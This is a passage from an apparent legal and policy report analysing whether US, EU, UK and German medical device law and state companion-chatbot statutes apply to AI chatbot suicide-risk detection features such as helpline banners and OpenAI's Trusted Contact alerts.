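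The FDA has also shown little interest in testing whether medical device law applies to commercial chatbots. In September 2026 the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that these chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, although some patient advocates want them to.

A disclaimer offers limited protection. If a company's terms of service deny any medical purpose but its advertisements promise to detect depression, the advertisements count too. The product's design can also count against the company. A classifier that is trained to recognise suicide risk, applies a danger threshold and sends its results to trained reviewers looks a lot like a screening tool. Marks, who suggested in 2018 that such software be regulated as a device, could fairly argue that the design shows its purpose whatever the label says. The FDA has not adopted that view, but the statute does not clearly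 prevent it from doing so. A platform that relies on a disclaimer therefore also depends partly on the FDA continuing not to regulate such software.

### What a device must show

The FDA places devices in Class I, II or III according to their risk. Unless a regulation exempts them, makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, running a quality management system and reporting certain harms and malfunctions.

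Class I devices are generally exempt from premarket review. For the others there are three main routes:

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, with a comparable device already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, meaning as safe and effective |
| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, with no comparable device | The device is safe and effective enough under the controls that the FDA sets for the new type |
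| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, without relying on a comparison with an earlier device |

Most AI devices so far have been in Class II and have used the 510(k) route. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* sets out the nearest existing example for mental health software. It covers prescription-only products that deliver therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The maker must provide clinical data, including a description of a validated model of behavioural therapy. The labelling must warn that the product is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for medication, and the version for doctors must summarise the clinical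 testing.

*FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025) lists reSET, an app for people with substance use disorders, among the products authorised under this regulation. Scott, who works on psychiatric devices at the FDA, told the advisers at the same meeting that the special controls also include software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials.

The trials are usually randomised, because many people in mental health studies improve whatever treatment they receive. The FDA wants the comparison group to get either an active alternative or a sham, an app that looks similar and takes as much time but lacks the therapeutic element. Otherwise, the treated group might improve more simply because they expected to or because someone was paying attention to them.

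Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista*, reported that the FDA had cleared a prescription smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. The app went through the 510(k) route, which in theory requires only a comparison with an existing device, but its maker still submitted results from a phase 3 trial, a large trial that is normally the last before authorisation.

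A crisis detector could not easily claim to be equivalent to these products, because it delivers no therapy. It would more likely need a De Novo request, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk high.

### Planned changes after authorisation

Device review is designed for products that stay much the same once they are on sale. A significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This requirement suits a hip implant better than a classifier whose maker may want to adjust it every few weeks.

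Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2022 by authorising predetermined change control plans, and the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The plan may require the maker to notify users or update the labelling.

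In August 2025, OpenAI decided to adjust the thresholds of classifiers that had underestimated some content. A plan could cover this kind of change. A regulated company might specify in advance how far a threshold could move, which test conversations it would use to check the new setting, and the lowest sensitivity it would accept. It could then respond quickly to missed cases within those limits. Replacing the underlying model, or contacting the police instead of showing a banner, would probably need a new review unless the plan had provided for it.

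### The November 2025 advisory committee

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by limiting the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, which excluded broadly available AI tools. The committee's advice therefore does not apply directly to ChatGPT or Meta AI, and the FDA does not have to follow it even for the products it covers.

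The FDA asked the committee to imagine a prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression who are not seeing a therapist. Members thought it could widen access to care but worried that it might miss or misread signs of harm. Before authorisation, they wanted to see the false-negative rate for safety events, which is the share of real emergencies that the system fails to recognise (100% minus the sensitivity). OpenAI and Meta have not published this figure for the alerts they send to contacts and parents.

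The committee also wanted trials to use better comparisons than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so almost any product that gives users attention may seem effective by comparison. John Torous, who had urged Facebook to treat its suicide screening as clinical research, raised the same problem with a speaker whose institute had evaluated digital treatments for depression. Members asked for outcomes beyond a standard depression questionnaire, such as how well people function in daily life. They also asked for studies that exclude as few people as possible, which matters for crisis features because a trial without suicidal participants cannot show how the product responds to them.

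The committee wanted the maker to watch for drift after authorisation, a gradual change in performance as the model or its users change. It also asked for clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm, and checks that the product had not spread beyond its authorised purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records a simpler suggestion, a button in the app that would connect the patient to emergency help in one tap.

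The FDA then made the hypothetical product riskier by removing the prescription, the clinician and finally the requirement that users already have a diagnosis. The committee members became much more cautious at each stage. To diagnose people without a clinician, the software would have to detect suicidality and rule out other illnesses, which the committee judged AI systems could not yet do reliably. Models have improved since then, but the maker would still have to prove that its own product could do this. For users aged 21 or under, members wanted large trials in that age group and continuous oversight by clinicians, and they were strongly uncomfortable with any product that lacked this oversight.

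ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are available without a prescription and respond to users with no clinician involved. If the committee's reasoning applied to their crisis features, those features would be among the higher-risk products.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper is not guidance, and the FDA stated that it proposes no policy changes.

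The paper's main idea is to judge a function's risk on two axes, which Lenz describes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The first axis is what the software does, and it has four levels: the software gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a health professional's supervision, or acts entirely on its own. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as a low-end example and prescribing medication as a high-end one. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

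On the first axis, a helpline banner would be near the low end, and a system that called the police without human review would be at the top. An alert reviewed by trained staff, as in OpenAI's Trusted Contact, would be on the supervised step only if those staff were health professionals.

The second axis is harder to apply because the most dangerous error is often a missed crisis, which produces no output. A parent who has switched on alerts may take getting no alert as a sign that their child is safe. The FDA would need to count this as reliance on an incorrect result for the framework to work for crisis detection.

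The FDA suggests gathering evidence through a process modelled on the way doctors qualify. The maker would first test the product's knowledge and safety on standard benchmarks, then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, for example by trying the product on real patients' past messages, having actors play patients, or running it silently alongside normal care. The vignette tests that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish resemble the first stage. The FDA is also considering stronger controls for products that patients use directly, because patients are less likely than clinicians to notice errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

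The most consequential proposal is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, writes that the FDA has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. This approach could suit a product whose maker can follow up its patients, but it would have been a poor fit for Facebook's wellness checks because the company mostly did not learn their outcomes.

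Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, or how the two axes relate to Classes I to III. Formal guidance may take years, as the main guidance documents on AI devices came several years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019. More specific guidance, on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, may arrive sooner. MedTech Dive found it on the FDA's list of documents in preparation for the current fiscal year.

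### No authorised product, but a pilot

The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device for mental health. It updated its public list of authorised AI devices on 4 September 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on an app maker's website, counted 1,614 authorisations on that list on 29 September, none for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same month that the agency had not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose. Some generative AI products have a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up development and review but does not give the company permission to sell the product.

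Some unauthorised products can nevertheless reach patients through the TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot, which is tied to a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance system mainly for older people. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency will not enforce premarket authorisation for participating devices used within that programme. The agency may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, makers must collect data on patient outcomes, report harms and eventually apply for authorisation. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the devices it selects.

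Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reported that the FDA had chosen a service from Limbic in which an AI voice agent delivers 20-minute therapy sessions by phone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic said it had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Even this lighter route therefore involved more outside scrutiny than a platform needs to launch a crisis alert.

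Most crisis interventions would not qualify for the pilot. Devices must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. A detector that scans the conversations of millions of people who have no clinician would fail the first condition and probably the second.

### Case 1: a helpline banner

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot displays a banner with helpline numbers when a classifier detects possible suicide risk, as Claude does. The company describes the banner as a safety feature and does not use it to tell users that they have a condition.

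The banner is probably not a device, because the company does not present it as a way to diagnose or treat anyone. The best argument that it is a device relies on the FDA's phrase about increasing access to mental health professionals, but a list of public helplines is weak evidence of a medical purpose.

The company should not count on the wellness guidance as a fallback, because a banner about suicide makes no claim about general health or lifestyle and so would not meet the FDA's criteria. If the agency did treat the banner as a device, the company would have a better case under the policy for low-risk software functions, which covers educational information for people recovering from addiction. Additional features could change the answer, since a tool that guided users through a course of exercises to reduce suicidal thoughts would look much more like treatment.

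### Case 2: a Trusted Contact alert

OpenAI's Trusted Contact is also probably outside device law at present, but with less certainty than the banner.

In OpenAI's favour, the notice asks a friend to check in and contains no diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Involving a friend or relative does not by itself make software a device. One example of a non-device function in the FDA's wellness guidance is software that records what a user eats and alerts a family member to unhealthy habits.

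That example concerns diet, whereas Trusted Contact concerns possible suicide. The feature detects signs that an individual is in danger and rates how serious they are, which resembles clinical monitoring. If the FDA decided this was a medical purpose, OpenAI could not rely on the Cures Act exclusion or the wellness guidance, and the feature would need premarket review unless the FDA made a specific exception for it.

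Small changes in how OpenAI described the feature could make that outcome more likely. A claim that it "identifies suicidal users" or "reduces suicide attempts" would be evidence of medical purpose. So would selling the alerts to clinics to monitor their patients. Anyone approving such a launch should read the marketing copy and help pages as carefully as the technical description.

### Case 3: an app sold as a suicide-risk detector

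Suppose a small company sells parents an app that reads a teenager's messages and rates the child's risk of suicide as high, medium or low. The FDA counts software as a mental health diagnostic if its maker intends it to help assess, evaluate or monitor a patient, even if the software never names a disorder. This app is very likely a device because its maker intends it to assess suicide risk.

None of the exemptions fits. The app's purpose relates to a mental health condition, so the wellness exclusion does not apply. Parents are not health professionals, so the app cannot qualify as clinical decision support. The company advertises the app for screening, which rules out the wellness guidance, and a wrong "low risk" result could lead a parent to do nothing in an emergency.

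The company would probably have to submit a De Novo request. The FDA already has a category for software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children by giving them a statistical estimate, but that software has a different purpose and user. The company should expect to provide the app's sensitivity and specificity against an independent clinical assessment, its false-negative rate, and tests of whether parents understand the results. The committee's views on young users suggest that advisers would also want a large trial in teenagers.

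The app maker would need all this for even a thousand customers because it states what its product does, while OpenAI can look for similar signs among a billion weekly users without any of it. This gives the app maker a reason to say less about the product. It could rename the app a "family mood journal", remove the word "suicide" from its website and add a disclaimer. But if the app still sorted teenagers by suicide risk, the FDA could use that function as evidence of what the company intended the app to do.

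## Deciding whether EU medical device law applies

In the EU, as in the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends first on the purpose the company gives it. The EU definition fits crisis detection better than the US one because it explicitly includes prediction. It also depends more heavily on the company's own description, so a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside device law in Europe about as easily as in the United States. But a product sold as a suicide-risk detector would probably fall into one of the two highest risk classes and need an outside review of its clinical evidence before launch.

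### Intended purpose

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose. These purposes include "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". A company that advertised software to forecast which people with depression will become suicidal would have trouble denying a medical purpose.

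The next item on the list covers injury and disability but leaves out prevention and prediction. A suicide attempt is an injury, so a company could argue that this item does not cover software that predicts attempts. But software that looks for suicidal thoughts could count as monitoring the illness behind them, and a later item, on investigating a "pathological process or state", might also cover a suicidal crisis. These counterarguments work well against an app whose advertising mentions depression, but less well against a feature whose maker speaks only of keeping users safe. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the point.

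The regulation defines a product's "intended purpose", the EU's term for intended use, by what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and sales statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The FDA also considers the product's design. Under the EU regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device, even when used in a hospital, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

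The Court of Justice applied an older version of this test in 2012, in *Brain Products v BioSemi*. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the brain and said it was not for medical use. Its competitor Brain Products asked a German court to stop the sales because the equipment had no medical device certification. The Court of Justice held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot company could rely on the same reasoning, as long as its advertisements and help pages match its disclaimer of medical use.

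No authority has to approve the company's decision in advance. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, tells software makers that they are responsible for the assessment. A national authority can disagree later, and a member state can ask the European Commission to decide whether a product is a device. But an authority would first have to notice the feature and suspect that it had a medical purpose.

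### How the EU's software guidance applies the test

Most companies decide whether the law applies by using MDCG 2019-11, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The group consists of member state representatives and a chair from the European Commission. It issued the guidance in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies and reviewers rely on it heavily when applying the regulation.

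In simplified form, its test for standalone software has four steps:

1. Does the product process input data and produce output?
2. Does it do more with the data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it?
3. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients, and not only for purposes such as population statistics?
4. Does the manufacturer intend it for one of the medical purposes in the regulation?

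A page of helpline numbers fails step 2, but a crisis classifier passes because it interprets messages and produces a judgement about the person who wrote them. It probably passes step 3 as well, although a company might object that its users are not patients. The outcome then depends on step 4. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explainer, says the answer depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how the software works.

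The 2025 revision puts more emphasis on a precise statement of intended purpose, according to NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025). A precise statement helps a company that wants to sell a medical product avoid the wrong risk class, and a platform that wants to avoid device law has an equally good reason to state precisely what its crisis feature is not for.

As under the FDA's rules, the feature would not be exempt just because the rest of the platform has no medical purpose. The guidance allows a manufacturer to divide software into modules, and only the modules with a medical purpose have to meet the device rules. The Court of Justice took the same approach in *Snitem* (2017), a case about software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. It held that a function which checks a patient's data for dangerous interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it does not act on the patient's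 body.

### Rule 11 and the class of a suicide-risk detector

The EU has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest. Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software to a class mainly by how badly a decision based on its output could hurt someone:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- If those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or surgery, the software is in class IIb.
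- If they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration, it is in class III.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Read literally, the rule puts a suicide-risk detector in class III, because a wrong "low risk" result could end in a death.

A manufacturer probably can't reach class I by arguing that a parent's decision to talk to a child has nothing to do with diagnosis or treatment. In its 2019 guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group treated Rule 11's phrase about diagnosis and treatment as a general description of how all medical device software works. The 2025 revision adds guidance on applying Rule 11 to disease prevention software, according to NSF.

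A better argument for a lower class comes from a grid in the guidance, which also takes into account how much the output influences care:

| Patient's situation | Output serves to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output only informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A suicidal crisis is critical, so the software's class depends on the column of the grid. The grid comes from an international framework in which screening for a condition counts as diagnosis, while triage and spotting early signs of disease count as driving clinical management. A suicide-risk detector could fit either description. The group's 2021 classification guidance puts software that diagnoses depression from a score based on symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep in class IIb. An error about suicide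 risk is more likely to be fatal than an error about depression in general.

Class IIb is the lowest class a manufacturer could reasonably expect, and the case for it is strongest if a clinician receives the result and makes an independent assessment. An app that sends a rating straight to a parent has no such check, so its maker should plan for class III.

### Clinical evaluation

The law that the European Parliament and Council passed in 2017 requires a clinical evaluation for every device, including those in class I. The manufacturer must plan how it will collect and assess clinical data, and then show that the device is safe, performs as intended and brings a clinical benefit that outweighs its risks. Guidance from 2020 divides the task into three parts for software. A maker of a suicide-risk detector would have to show:

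- *Valid clinical association*: that the signs the software looks for are in fact related to suicide risk, for example through published research on how people write before an attempt.
- *Technical performance*: that the software processes its input correctly and consistently.
- *Clinical performance*: that its results are right for the people who will actually use it. The usual measures include sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value.

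A company could still pass the clinical evaluation with good evidence that its detector finds the right people but little evidence that those people fare better afterwards. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so an accurate result can itself count as a benefit. The evidence required depends on what the company claims. If it says its alerts reduce suicide attempts, it has to support that with data on attempts, but it needs less evidence if it claims only to identify people at risk.

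### When the company must run its own study

A clinical investigation is a study with human participants that assesses a device's safety or performance. The regulation generally requires one for class III devices. The main exceptions are for modified versions of a manufacturer's existing device and for products closely equivalent to one already on sale. To rely on a competitor's device, the manufacturer needs a contract that gives it full access to the competitor's technical documentation. A company with a new kind of suicide-risk detector is unlikely to find an equivalent device, and even less likely to find a competitor willing to grant that access.

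The manufacturer of a class IIb device may be able to rely on published studies and other existing data, so the difference between the two classes could determine whether anyone tests the product on real people before launch. But data about one classifier are weak evidence about another with different training data and a different threshold, so a reviewer could still conclude that the manufacturer needs its own study.

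The regulation does not require an investigation to be randomised. A detector's maker could run the software on volunteers' messages while clinicians interviewed the same people without seeing its results. That design would measure accuracy well but could not show whether an alert helps. An investigation needs ethical review and informed consent. If the participants are teenagers, a parent or other legal representative must consent, and the researchers must respect a refusal from any child able to understand the decision. The need for a parent's consent may exclude some of the teenagers who most want to hide their distress from their parents, which would make the results better or worse than in ordinary use.

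### Review by a notified body

In the EU, which has no central equivalent of the FDA for devices, independent organisations called notified bodies review products in classes IIa, IIb and III. Many of these bodies are private companies. National authorities designate and supervise them, and manufacturers pay them for the reviews. Manufacturers of most class I devices, including software, declare conformity themselves.

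The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines its technical and clinical evidence. For class III, it assesses the documentation for each device. For class IIb, it may assess a sample from a group of similar products, although sampling doesn't help a company with only one product. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

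### Duties after release

After certification, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on the product in use, usually under a plan for post-market clinical follow-up, and update its clinical evaluation with the results. For class IIb and III devices, it must also write a safety report at least once a year. For class III devices, it must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, written partly for patients if they are meant to use the device. Parents who bought a class III app could therefore read a summary of the evidence behind it, which ChatGPT users cannot do for Trusted Contact.

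Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. An incident can qualify even if the device contributed to the death only indirectly. This is difficult to apply to missed cases, because a company that lists a sensitivity of 80% in its instructions has already disclosed that its detector will miss some, and may argue that a particular miss was not a malfunction. The follow-up plan has to cover missed cases, because a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% may never show up in individual incident reports.

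A manufacturer must also get its notified body's approval for substantial changes. A company that adjusts a threshold every few weeks would have the same difficulty as under the FDA's rules, although with the FDA it could at least agree on a change plan in advance.

### How the AI Act treats medical devices

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of rules for some devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs review by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices, and that only a narrow group may be exempt, such as some class I devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. A suicide-risk detector in class IIb or III would be high-risk.

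Its manufacturer would then have duties covering risk management, the quality of training and test data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The instructions would have to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The notified body would check all this during the ordinary device review, so the manufacturer would not need a separate certificate. The AI Act also exempts changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer specified them in the first one, which resembles the FDA's change control plans.

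None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

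Device manufacturers' associations wanted more than a delay and asked for a single route through device law. The Omnibus gave a similar route to machinery makers but not to them. Instead, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already provides equal protection. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to prepare for both laws until then.

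The Omnibus also has a transitional rule that could matter more than the new dates. A system on the market before August 2028 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that. A company that certified a crisis detector in early 2028 could avoid the duties as long as it did not significantly change the design. A new underlying model would probably count as a significant change, and AI companies replace their models often.

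The Omnibus's new definition of a "safety component" does not make general-purpose chatbots high-risk. The definition includes any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, which fairly describes how companies present their crisis classifiers. But such a component makes a system high-risk only inside a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that needs outside review, and a general-purpose chatbot is not such a product.

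Systems that call the police could also fall under Annex III, which includes AI for classifying emergency calls, setting priorities when dispatching police or ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. A classifier that decides which users' cases reach the police does something similar, although a message to a chatbot is not an emergency call in the usual sense and a company that refers cases does not dispatch anyone. Any company planning such a feature should get legal advice on this point well before December 2027.

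### The proposed reform of the device rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed broadly simplifying device law. The proposal would relax classification for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's device-industry column *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Taylor Wessing adds that device law would become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent.

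The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has backed a version that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments adopted their common position on 8 December. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text, and the current rules apply until it takes effect.

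TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German testing industry's association, welcomes parts of the governments' position but warns that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI would create safety gaps. Some of the association's members earn money from such checks. The statement proposes lighter and cheaper reviews for manufacturers with a proven record, instead of lowering requirements for everyone. A first-time maker of a suicide-risk detector would have no such record, so it would still get a full review.

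Looser classification rules would help most with products near the border between class I and class IIa. A suicide-risk detector is far from that border and would stay in a high class as long as the law links a product's class to the worst likely result of an error.

### Evidence by risk in the UK

The UK decides separately whether a company may sell a product and whether the health service should use it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much the software does. An app that shows every user the same advice on coping with stress is unlikely to be a device. One that analyses a user's answers to estimate the risk of self-harm probably is, if its maker presents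 it for that purpose.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, has an evidence standards framework for digital products. The framework is voluntary. It sorts products into three tiers by what they are for:

- Tier A products save money or staff time and have no direct effect on patients' health.
- Tier B products help people look after their own health, for example by giving information or keeping a symptom diary.
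- Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or guide decisions about care.

NICE expects more evidence in the higher tiers. A helpline banner would fit in tier B, where its maker should show that the information is reliable and up to date. A suicide-risk detector belongs in tier C, where NICE wants effectiveness studies relevant to British care and a plan for tracking performance after adoption. The framework also covers safeguards for vulnerable users, which would matter for both products.

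NICE's approach is a sensible way to match evidence to risk, and a platform could adopt it now. But NICE has influence only over companies that want the health service to use or pay for their products, so a company that offers its chatbot directly to the public doesn't need its approval.

### Provisional listing in Germany

Germany also uses payment as an incentive, and it formally allows a product to be released before its trial is finished. Under its scheme for digital health applications (DiGA), doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe approved apps, and public health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides whether to approve each app within three months. The app must already be a certified medical device, so the scheme's requirements are additional to those of EU device law.

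To get a permanent listing, the manufacturer must show a positive effect on care in a study that compares users with people who did not use the app. A manufacturer without that proof can apply for a provisional listing of up to 12 months, which may be extended by up to 12 more. It must submit early data that make a benefit plausible and an evaluation plan from an independent scientific institution. The institute removes an app from the list if the trial does not show the benefit, and it has removed several.

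Insurers have complained, fairly, that they pay for unproven apps during the trial period. But the arrangement has an advantage over Facebook's programme because the manufacturer commits to a study with a deadline before the product spreads, and loses its listing if the study fails.

A suicide-risk detector would have trouble qualifying for Germany's scheme for listing health apps. Class III devices are ineligible, as are apps whose only purpose is to prevent illness in healthy people. Germany admitted class IIb devices in 2024, but their makers must prove a medical benefit with a prospective comparative study, which follows people forward from the start. Several of the listed apps for mental health conditions advise against use by people who are acutely suicidal, so even the comparatively good evidence for these apps provides little information about users in crisis.

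### The Trusted Contact alert

OpenAI's Trusted Contact passes the first three steps of the EU's software test fairly easily. Notifying the contact is only communication, but the monitoring that leads to the notice interprets conversations and produces a judgement about one user, for that user's benefit.

At the fourth step, OpenAI can point out that it describes Trusted Contact as a way to connect people with someone they trust, and that ChatGPT is general-purpose software. This is probably enough to keep the feature outside device law under the EU's definition. OpenAI's position is a little safer there than in the United States, where the FDA could also cite the feature's design, but bolder marketing claims would weaken it in both places.

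If Trusted Contact were a device, human review before each notice would favor class IIb over class III, especially if the reviewers were clinicians. But the reviewers see only the cases the software flags, so they cannot correct its misses, the errors most likely to end in a death. OpenAI would need a notified body's certificate, evidence of the alert's sensitivity and specificity, and a plan for tracking what happens after notices go out, none of which it has published. From August 2028, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could also apply.

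### The US and EU routes compared

| | United States (FDA) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or condition. The FDA can infer intent from claims, design and distribution. | The maker intends a medical purpose, which includes predicting disease. The maker's own materials are the main evidence. |
| **Reviewer** | The FDA | A notified body for classes IIa, IIb and III. The maker certifies most class I products itself. |
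| **Evidence before launch** | Depends on the route. A new kind of suicide-risk detector would probably need a De Novo request with clinical data. | A clinical evaluation for every device, and generally a clinical investigation in class III. Neither has to include a randomised trial. |
| **Duties after launch** | Report certain harms and malfunctions, and submit significant changes for review unless an accepted plan covers them. | Follow up clinical performance, report serious incidents and get approval for substantial changes. Classes IIb and III also need yearly safety reports. AI Act duties start in August 2028. |
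| **General-purpose chatbots** | Outside device law in practice, partly because the FDA has not tested the question. | Outside device law unless the maker gives the chatbot or one of its modules a medical purpose. |
| **Trusted Contact** | Probably not a device at present, though its design could count against OpenAI. | Probably not a device. If it were, class IIb or III. |

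## Crisis duties that apply outside medical device law

A company that keeps its chatbot outside medical device law still has legal duties towards users in crisis. In the United States these duties come mainly from the states, twelve of which had passed chatbot laws with crisis requirements by the end of August 2026. In the EU they come from platform law, while data protection law limits what a company may scan for. Most of these rules require a company to have a response in place, but few require evidence that it works, and the main ones do not require a trial.

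### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

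General-purpose chatbots may still be covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, counts ChatGPT and Gemini among the systems that can be companion chatbots, partly because they use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. According to the same analysis, SB 243 applies only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot, so a company with a single chatbot could argue that it is exempt.

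An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express any of these. The duty covers users of every age, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

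From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must contain:

- the number of crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year
- the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- the protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

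The law limits the report to these items, which excludes the number of notifications that went to people who were not at risk, the number of users who contacted a helpline, and how any of them fared. A company may publish such figures elsewhere, but SB 243 does not require it to. The report's single number will have the same weakness as Facebook's count of wellness checks, and an operator could double it just by lowering its threshold for sending notifications.

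SB 243 also obliges operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It does not define the phrase or give an agency the power to define it. Clinicians usually measure suicidal thoughts with validated, structured questions, whereas a chatbot operator generally has only what the user wrote. A strict reading would require a study comparing the operator's classifier results with an independent assessment of the same people, while a loose reading would let the operator base its classifier on published research into how suicidal people write. Under either reading, the requirement covers only measurement, so an operator could meet it in full even if its referral message didn't help anyone.

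Courts may have to settle the meaning, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A plaintiff would have to show that the violation caused the injury, which would be difficult if the complaint were only about poor measurement.

### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify, so a general-purpose chatbot that never asks about emotions unprompted may fall outside the law. A California trade association has urged the state's legislators to adopt this narrower definition.

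New York requires the operator to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and that refers the user to a crisis service when it detects them. The requirement to detect is explicit, while SB 243 mostly implies it. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

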